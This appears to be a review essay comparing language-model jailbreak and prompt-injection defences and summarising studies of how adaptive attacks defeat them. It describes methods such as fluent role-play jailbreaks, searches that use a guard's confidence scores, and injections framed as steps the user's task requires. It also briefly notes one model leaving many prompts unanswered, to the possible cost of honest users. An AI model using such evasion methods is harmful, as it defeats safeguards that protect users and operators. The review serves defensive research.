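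The resulting suffixes had lower perplexity than typical user prompts and still jailbroke common models of the time. They also used strategies familiar from human jailbreaks, although the search used no examples of them.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues still wrote that low-perplexity prompts could not jailbreak models, at least well-aligned ones such as Llama 2. They had some evidence, because the method of Zhu and colleagues had failed against Llama in their own tests. But their claim was about automated searches. Zeng and colleagues had already shown that fluent jailbreaks existed by using everyday persuasive language to get GPT-4 to comply.

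Mura and colleagues later compared several attacks under the same filter. They used a sliding window of ten tokens and set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts exceeded it, far fewer than Jain and colleagues had flagged. These are the attack success rates before and after filtering on four small models, for 159 harmful requests:

| Model | Plain request | GCG suffix | Long template | LatentBreak |
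|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17% → 17% | 80% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 76% → 71% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34% → 34% | 90% → 0% | 89% → 0% | 75% → 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% → 6% | 40% → 0% | 79% → 0% | 55% → 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 28% → 24% |

The long templates came from a different attack, also called AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks originally written by people. They are readable and have a low average perplexity, but every successful one contained at least one odd stretch of text that the sliding window caught. Success rates on Vicuna also fell for two attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, from 66% to 19% for PAIR and from 70% to 15% for TAP.

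A good perplexity filter therefore catches more than gibberish, and an attack has to be fluent throughout to get past it. LatentBreak, which keeps the request short and changes only a few of its words, mostly got past, although it was not designed to keep perplexity low.

The first column of the table shows that the filter stopped none of the plain harmful requests that these models were willing to answer. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and people can ask for harmful things in ordinary words. The exact threshold is also somewhat uncertain, since 0.5% of 600 is three prompts, and a few unusual ones could have moved it.

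### Google's test on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter against prompt injection. The attacker hid instructions in a shared calendar event, and an attack succeeded only if the model made the function call that leaked the user's passport number. They set the filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless material, and used attacks they had developed against an undefended Gemini 2.0 (now an old model).

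With the filter in place, the best text from TAP still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the best from another method that writes natural language succeeded 65%. In the test by Mura and colleagues, the filter had stopped most of TAP's otherwise successful attacks, but the two tests used different filters and gave the attackers different tasks. An injected instruction can look like an ordinary office message, so it may contain no odd stretch of text for a filter to find.

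The third method, Beam Search, adds a string of random tokens, which a perplexity filter should catch. On the older Gemini 1.5, the filter caught between 68% and 90% of these texts, with at most 1% false positives. On Gemini 2.0, however, the best Beam Search text succeeded 97.8% of the time.

The models and the measures both differ. A detection rate averages over all the attacks, whereas the success rate here is for the attacker's best text. If a filter catches 75% of such texts and an attacker has ten independent ones, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If one gets through, the attacker can use it on every victim.

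Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity. AI agents often read such text, so a threshold that works for email may block many legitimate technical documents.

### SmoothLLM and its condition

SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of suffixes. As *SmoothLLM* (2023) defines it, the defence works like this:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each, chosen at random.
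2. The language model answers every copy, and a judge program decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. The defence takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side.

The user receives a jailbroken answer if most of the answers are jailbreaks, so the defence depends on the typos breaking the attack in at least half of the copies. Voting makes whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy even more likely overall. With ten copies, if the typos break the attack in each with probability 0.8, the chance that they break it in at least five is 99%. If the probability is only 0.3, the chance is 15%, so a single altered copy would have been safer.

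SmoothLLM's guarantee requires the suffix to be "k-unstable". *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a probabilistic version of the guarantee, explains that this means the jailbreak must fail for every suffix that differs from the original in at least k characters. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, the suffix makes up half of them, and SmoothLLM changes 20 characters in each copy. About 10 of the changes will fall in the suffix. If k is 5, over 99% of copies will have enough changes there to break the attack. If k is 25, none will, because SmoothLLM changes only 20 characters.

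Changing only a few characters was enough to make GCG suffixes fail. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that in published tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% by changing 10% of the characters, for two of the three kinds of change.

In a role-play request, the harmful meaning runs through the whole text. Readers and language models can usually follow a story with one wrong character in ten. So no number of typos within SmoothLLM's limit will reliably break the attack, and the formula behind the guarantee gives the defence no chance of success. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to an attack like this.

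Typos can even help an attacker. Shi and colleagues took a weak injection and randomly dropped vowels and switched capitals over 100 rounds, keeping the best version. Its success rate on conversations they had not used in the search rose from 4% to 32%. SmoothLLM doesn't select its typos this way, but the result shows that misspelling an instruction doesn't always weaken it.

By 2024, researchers knew that SmoothLLM was weaker against readable attacks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reported that SmoothLLM's character changes gave only moderate protection against PAIR and made ordinary answers worse. The paper's own defence, Semantic Smoothing, replaced those changes with paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites, then took a vote as SmoothLLM does. But a faithful rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning, which is what makes a fluent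 jailbreak harmful.

### Erase-and-Check and its condition

Erase-and-Check uses the suffix's position at the end of the prompt. In its simplest form, it runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with the last token deleted, then with the last two deleted, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch attacked requests at least as often as its filter catches the same requests without a suffix. Pratap and colleagues give the published rates as 92% and 99% for two filters.

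Checking shortened versions of a prompt takes extra computation and raises the risk of false alarms. With d at 20, the filter checks 21 versions of every prompt. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts at each length, the defence blocks between 1% and 21% of harmless prompts, depending on how much the errors overlap. For example, it might block a question about how to kill a frozen program because one of the versions it checks lacks the last two words.

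Erase-and-Check's guarantee applies only when removing a short ending exposes a request that the filter recognises as harmful. A fluent jailbreak may have no such ending. If its pretext comes first, deleting the final sentences leaves the pretext in place. The guarantee then adds nothing, and Erase-and-Check does about as well as its filter alone, which could still be very good if the filter recognises the harmful request despite the pretext.

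### The audit by Pratap and colleagues

Pratap and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail. For each of six defences, they predicted the results they should see if fluent jailbreaks violated its assumptions, and fixed these predictions before inspecting the data. They ran the defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all on a local workstation.

They wrote some of their 100 single-turn prompts themselves and took the rest from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub. The prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and rewording. An automated judge decided whether each answer was a jailbreak, and three people checked a sample of its decisions.

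They defined the jailbreaks they were studying as fluent text with no short stretch whose removal would make it harmless. Perplexity filters need attacks that aren't fluent, and Erase-and-Check needs attacks that contain such a stretch, so some of the predicted failures follow almost directly from the definition. The experiment could still show whether jailbreaks in circulation fit the definition and how much protection the filters still gave.

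These are the attack success rates for the five defences tested on single-turn prompts. Self-Denoised Smoothing makes seven copies of the prompt, hides 30% of the tokens in each, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote across the copies.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
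| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

No defence improved the average by more than 2.7 percentage points. But four of the six models refused every prompt without a defence, so adding one could not improve their results. The evidence about protection comes from Phi-4 and Granite, which together complied with 80 of 200 prompts. Choosing a different model made much more difference than adding a defence.

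The perplexity result is the clearest. Pratap and colleagues predicted almost no detections and found none in 3,000 records. Those records come from 600 conversations, each scored at five thresholds, and a prompt that doesn't reach the lowest threshold can't reach the others. The six models also received the same prompts, so the result rests on about 100 separate prompts. By the rule of three, the detection rate on prompts like these could still be as high as 3%, which would also be poor.

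Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks scored at or below the range of ordinary prompts, so no threshold could block these attacks without also blocking most honest users. The total variation bound implies the same limit for any measure on which attacks and honest inputs overlap. The filter's inventors had already said that it fails on jailbreaks written by people.

A filter that never fires can't change a success rate, yet Phi-4's rate in the last column is 11% instead of 24%, and Gemma's is 5% instead of 0%. These differences must have some other cause, such as randomness in the models' answers. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it also shouldn't have raised DeepSeek's rate from 0% to 11%. Differences of around ten points in this table may therefore mean very little.

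This matters for the audit's most striking claim, that a defence can make a model less safe. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. That increase is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is one of 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing.

The claim is still plausible. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disturb the wording a model has learned to refuse, which could lead a borderline model to comply. The vote could strengthen this effect on prompts the model already answers more than half the time. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in 2023. When they split words into unusual tokens to disrupt suffixes, Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%.

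Pratap and colleagues predicted that the amount of text Erase-and-Check deleted would make no difference. The success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (50% was 198 tokens on average). In all 1,800 records, the filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict. These results match the prediction, although three large cuts are a coarse substitute for deleting one token at a time.

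Self-Denoised Smoothing was predicted to rebuild the attack, because the model would fill the gaps in a story with more of the same story. Phi-4's attack success rate rose, as predicted, though the increase was not statistically significant. Granite's rate instead fell from 56% to 28%, the largest change in the table and very unlikely to be chance. Halving the success rate on the most vulnerable model looks like real protection, at least for that model, although Pratap and colleagues treat the defence as a source of noise. The results exclude the roughly 7% of conversations with this defence that ended in errors.

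Semantic Smoothing performed as predicted, with rates above the undefended level on both vulnerable models.

The attack set was static, since none of the prompts were adapted to a defence, but the prompts looked natural. The results show that copied prompts can get past these defences, and an attacker who knew which defence was in place might do better. Developers can also train their models against public prompts, which may be one reason four models refused them all.

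### When the harm builds up over several messages

Pratap and colleagues tested the sixth defence, a conversation monitor, on attacks that split a harmful goal over four messages. The published design checks the whole conversation after each message but doesn't specify how to add up the evidence. Pratap and colleagues chose a standard method called CUSUM:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + evidence from the latest message)

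A message's score is positive if it looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks more like ordinary conversation. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. If four polite messages score −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.1, the total never rises above 0.1. CUSUM is provably the best rule of its kind for detecting a change quickly, but only if scores tend to be positive once an attack has begun.

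In 6,000 conversations, 2,526 attacks succeeded, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 (12%) of them. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations where no jailbreak occurred. Pratap and colleagues call these alarms false positives, but the conversations appear to have been failed attacks, and flagging a failed attack is not a mistake. The 15% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt honest users.

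The low detection rate is worrying, especially since the monitor's developers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own test set. But the CUSUM rule was not the developers' own, and the result pools keyword-based and language-model scoring of messages. A better scoring method might have caught many more attacks.

The overall success rate of 42% can't be compared with the 13% for single-turn prompts without a defence, because the attacks were different. Pratap and colleagues also didn't report how often the four-message attacks succeed without the monitor, so the audit doesn't show how many attacks the monitor prevented. The differences between models are still informative. The four-message attacks succeeded 5% of the time against OLMo, 35% against Qwen and 76% against DeepSeek, which had refused all 100 single-turn prompts without a defence.

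## How much protection do language-model defences lose when the attacker adapts?

Most developers test language-model defences as Pratap and colleagues did, with attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence.

### Why developers reuse old attacks

Nasr and colleagues describe two common ways that developers test their defences. Some reuse a fixed set of published jailbreaks or prompt injections. Others run a general-purpose automated attack such as GCG, with a modest computing budget and without adapting it to the defence. Both kinds of test are easy to repeat and compare with other people's results.

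Testing language-model defences against stronger attacks takes much more time and money than it did for image classifiers, where simple programs found weaknesses better than any person could. Words can't be changed gradually the way pixels can, and a small change in wording can alter a model's answer unpredictably, so automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning. Skilled people often do better, but they are expensive.

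Attacks also succeed much less often when testers reuse them on another model. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had one language model try up to 15 times to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then resent 62 successful input sequences, unchanged, three times to each target. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A tester who used only proven attacks could therefore still measure a 12% success rate on a different model.

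The model the attacks come from also matters. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Gemini was the easiest of the three to beat, so attacks collected from an easy target may be a poor test of a harder one.

Developers also tend to train and test their defences on similar material. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that guards learn from a fixed set of injection templates and can miss patterns outside it. Developers who instead retrain the main model often take their examples from a few handwritten templates. If the test uses the same templates, a defence can score well by recognising them from its training.

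Guards give uneven results on attacks taken from existing sources. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public test in which a model carries out office and travel tasks with software tools while reading material that may contain injections. Its standard injection template succeeded 30% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a guard called PromptGuard reduced this only to 26%, while another, PIGuard, reduced it to zero. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third guard, made by the company Protect AI, flagged 61 of 100 injections from another collection. However, these guards may have seen similar attacks in training.

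Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a cleaner test by the safety company Apollo Research. The test concerned Auto Mode, a guard that reviews actions before Anthropic's coding agent takes them. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and held back another. After Anthropic improved the guard, it caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement carried over to unseen attacks, although the same team had made both sets.

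### Twelve defences against attacks that learn

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published or commercial defences. Their team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had earlier broken many image defences. They used four families of attack (gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and people), all of which follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more attack texts.
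2. Score each text by how close it comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the attacker's material or method, and start again.

The attack families differ mainly in how they update. A gradient attack uses the target's internal parameters to work out which tokens to replace. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and training adjusts its parameters to improve its next proposals. A search keeps a pool of texts and has a language model vary the best ones. A human attacker looks at what happened and tries another idea.

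The score has to reward near misses, because recording only success or failure would give a search no guidance until its first success. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. Attackers can learn to exploit such scores. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score but showed nothing about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand.

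Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. One successful type of injection presented the malicious step as something the user's task required, so repeating the task didn't help. The third, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. A reinforcement learning attack beat it 98% of the time, and a gradient attack did so 96% of the time.

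Another three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, retrain the model on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%. Image researchers had already found that training on fixed or weak attacks gives little protection against stronger ones.

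Four of the defences are guards, namely PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor. The search received each guard's verdict and confidence score, which showed whether a text was becoming less suspicious to the guard. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the other three.

The last two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the text that follows. If the detector fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent still takes the same action, such as sending an email, the instruction must have come from the material it read.

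Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the search found texts that misled the agent only in the first run. Against Data Sentinel, reinforcement learning got the main model to carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

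The attack on Data Sentinel made almost no progress at first. Midway through training, it produced a few texts that partly worked, then improved quickly. A tester who had stopped early would have recorded the defence as robust.

### How much of the rise is the defence's fault?

A rise from 2% to 96% looks like the collapse of a defence. But an adaptive attack is usually also a better attack, and it would succeed more often even with no defence in place. Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on undefended models, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are their results on AgentDojo, with the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed in the last column:

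| Model and defence | Fixed template | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
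| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| retrained as MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

A defence's protection can be expressed as the share of successful attacks that it prevents:

protection = 1 − (success rate with the defence ÷ success rate without it)

MetaSecAlign's protection fell from 86% (1 − 5/35) against the fixed template to 4% (1 − 96/100) against the search. MELON's fell from 100% to 11%, and PIGuard's from 100% to 29%. Spotlighting's fell only from 7% to 1%, because it gave little protection even against the template. The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose by 71 points, but the rate against undefended Gemini rose by 70.

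The results on GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The template never succeeded, whether the model had one of the seven add-on defences or none. A developer using it would have found every defence perfect and could not have told that the model was resisting the template by itself. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Spotlighting and PIGuard each prevented over a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The search had about 80 cases, so the difference between 75% and 81% could easily be chance, but the drops with Spotlighting and PIGuard are too large for that.

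Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard's protection, down from 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at an acceptable false-positive rate.

Zhan and colleagues offer another way to separate a stronger attack from an adaptive one. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and a Llama 3 model. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. When they optimised an added string against each defence, the attacks succeeded more than half the time in every case. On the Llama agent, that is over five times the undefended rate, so weak defences can't explain the whole rise.

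For two of the defences, they also tried strings optimised against an undefended agent:

| Defence and agent | String optimised without the defence | String optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from heavy automated searches, but targeting the defence raised the attack success rate by 26 to 52 percentage points. The detection rate of Protect AI's guard fell from 61% on plain injections to 1% on the strings for Vicuna and 10% on those for Llama. A developer who relied on a heavy search that ignored the defence would have missed most of the risk in three of the four rows.

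Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, which few real attackers have. They also tested each defence alone and didn't measure how much legitimate material it blocked. The models are now far out of date, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between the columns.

Attackers with much less access benefit from feedback too. In three of their scenarios, Jain, Hartmann and Li compared an attacking model that could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies with one that couldn't. The model with feedback won 13 of 36 contests and the other won none. Both had 15 attempts, so repetition can't explain the difference.

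### People against programs

For the human part of their study, Nasr and colleagues held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants attacked agents in 40 challenges and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

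A defence that someone eventually breaks can still make attacks much less likely to succeed. Each defended challenge had an undefended counterpart with the same task and models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If every submission had the same chance, an attacker would need about 9 attempts on average without the defence and 250 with it. Somebody still got through, but that many failures would be risky for an attacker on a service that watches for them.

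The other comparisons are less consistent. Spotlighting cut the success rate on Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7%, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate was higher with the defence (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Participants put different amounts of effort into different challenges, and many were beginners, so this increase is weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 challenges, each a combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries on each, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours people partly because there were so many of them. If twenty people each had an independent 20% chance of beating a challenge, for example, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 99%. The search had only one run at each challenge, and its results varied a lot between runs.

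It is fairer to compare the search with individual participants. Only three attempted all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two challenges more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. Automated search was therefore already about as good as a dedicated contestant in 2025. A developer could reasonably use it in place of one tester, but not in place of hundreds, who could find weaknesses that it missed.

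The gap between people and programs had been wider a year earlier. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defences built on a small Llama model. The testers could hold a conversation with the model and had up to 30 minutes per attempt. They succeeded on between 52% and 88% of harmful requests. Against three of the defences, Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked:

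| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | 8% | 52% |
| LAT | 10% | 75% |
| DERTA | 68% | 88% |

Li and colleagues warn that the columns aren't strictly comparable, because people could send several messages while most of the programs' attacks used only one. The difference still matters in practice, since real users can also send several messages. Circuit Breakers looked strong against the programs of 2024, but a year later Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack beat it every time.

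### Why the gaps differ so much

Studies of adaptive attacks all find higher success rates than fixed attacks would suggest, but the size of the increase varies enormously:

| Study | Target | Fixed attacks or first try | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama 3 agent, any of the defences tested | under 9% | over 50% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, average over defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |
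| Jain, Hartmann and Li | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Jain, Hartmann and Li | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% |
| *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* | Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% |

Part of the variation comes from how the studies calculate their results. He et al. took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence, then averaged the results across defences. Their fixed attacks were therefore not especially weak, which leaves less room for a rise. They measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack than the rest, some of the 20-point increase on Qwen3-4B comes from the choice of cases. The increase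 on a Llama model was 11.5 points.

Adaptive attacks still succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. He and colleagues argue that such defences check whether the material an agent reads resembles an injection, and an attacker can change the wording without changing the goal. They propose a defence that instead checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for. This gives them a stake in the diagnosis, but it fits how the attacks on the guards and MELON succeeded.

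How attempts are counted also affects the two Claude results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* disguised each of 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed ways, such as encoding it or wrapping it in a stock role-play. Of the resulting 46,956 attempts against each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. The adaptive attack, TAP, searches a tree of prompts for each request, but the whole search counts as one attempt.

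On Opus 4.8, TAP's success rate is therefore about 50 times that of the fixed disguises, but this ratio counts each disguise separately. Together, the six disguises worked on at most 80 of 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. TAP worked on 8.5%, so its rate per request is still at least eight times as high. Either way, the disguises almost never work against these models.

An attacker's success also depends on how many attempts and how much feedback it gets. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per case and gave the search the guards' confidence scores. Jain, Hartmann and Li stopped at 15 rounds, when the success rate was still rising, and TAP's tree was only three levels deep. The lower success rates in the 2026 studies could therefore partly reflect a less persistent attacker, though the extra queries were often unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues' search needed no more than 13 queries in half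 of its successful cases on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether the target remembers earlier attempts can matter even more. Jain, Hartmann and Li normally gave the target a fresh session each round, so only the attacker could learn from earlier rounds. In a separate test on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests with fresh sessions but 31% when the target could see the earlier rounds. An attacker who can open a new session for every attempt avoids this disadvantage.

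The goals differ too. An injected instruction can ask for something that would be harmless in another context, such as inviting a person to a work channel. The jailbreaks in the Claude study had to produce material that at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated as harmful. Developers have worked hard to train models to refuse such requests, so these jailbreaks should succeed less often.

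Fable 5's lower rate is also partly due to unanswered prompts. Over the TAP attempts and a set of persuasive prompts, it gave no answer to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that got an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Not answering protects against misuse, but it could also frustrate honest users, which the study didn't measure.

Some fixed attacks are much stronger than others. The disguises in the Claude study were mostly crude, because an encoded message or a well-known role-play script is easy to recognise. The same study also had an attacking model rewrite each request once in persuasive everyday language, with no feedback from the target. These are the success rates next to those of the adaptive search:

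| Model | Persuasive rewrite, one try | Adaptive search (TAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

Natural-looking wording alone did nearly as well on Fable 5.1 as a search that used feedback from failed attempts, but it achieved very little on Fable 5. The attacking model used on Fable 5.1 was newer, so differences between rows are less reliable than those within a row. A developer who had tested with persuasive prompts would have judged the risk from this search fairly well on Fable 5.1 but underestimated it about twelvefold on Fable 5.

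A fixed test can also mislead if its attacks were designed for an older model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Auto Mode on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times, with attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models with Auto Mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so Auto Mode had almost nothing to stop. The same attacks did work against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 19% of the time with its guard off and 5.8% with it on.

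Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* under the name wunderwuzzi (2026). He reported that a targeted attack on one of those models, with Auto Mode on, succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

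## Are crude tests good enough if most real attackers are unskilled?

Most attackers are not experts like Rehberger or the researchers who broke the twelve defences. They want money or forbidden content for little effort, and when one target resists they try an easier one. A filter that stops them is worth having even if an expert can get past it. On this view, a test against experts with unlimited time measures a threat that few systems face, and a developer who designs for it will spend money and block honest users for little gain.

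*SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, argues on economic grounds that worst-case attacks are the exception, because attackers try to evade a detector only if doing so is profitable. On this view, a defence works by making attacks more expensive.

### The case for testing against ordinary attackers

The best-known version of this argument is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). Their team included researchers from Meta and the antivirus maker Norton. They looked through the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI systems, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or adversarial examples.

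They also thought researchers were measuring the wrong resources. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, but an attacker who wants to start earning may care more about time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 but submitted first.

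Attackers also get less feedback from many real systems than from a research model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which had several layers and didn't show its verdict at once. A spammer had to get past every layer, often without knowing which action had raised suspicion. This point applies less well to chatbots, because a user sees a refusal within seconds and can try again.

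*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors. It argues that outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and usually can't query it, so defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for the resources they take. But attackers can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that help. The first- and third-placed teams in the phishing contest relied only on their knowledge of the field. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still be highly skilled.

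### Pages that fooled a phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose detector used deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages and passed them to human analysts. Most of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that had been known for decades. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

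This supports their claim that attackers use simple methods, but it doesn't support testing with crude attacks. The old tricks took little skill and still confused a modern commercial detector, so they were easy to use without being crude. A developer who had tested the detector only on pages it easily recognised would have missed them.

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had evaded a working detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages, which a company had supplied, were badly made, and most participants easily recognised pages like these. But some well-made pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. The detector's miss rate therefore overstates the harm from careless attackers, but not from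 careful ones.

### Amateurs who write jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 language model jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites from December 2022 to December 2023. The models are long out of date, but the collection gives a good picture of the people who share jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, and Shen and colleagues concluded that most were amateurs. Only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

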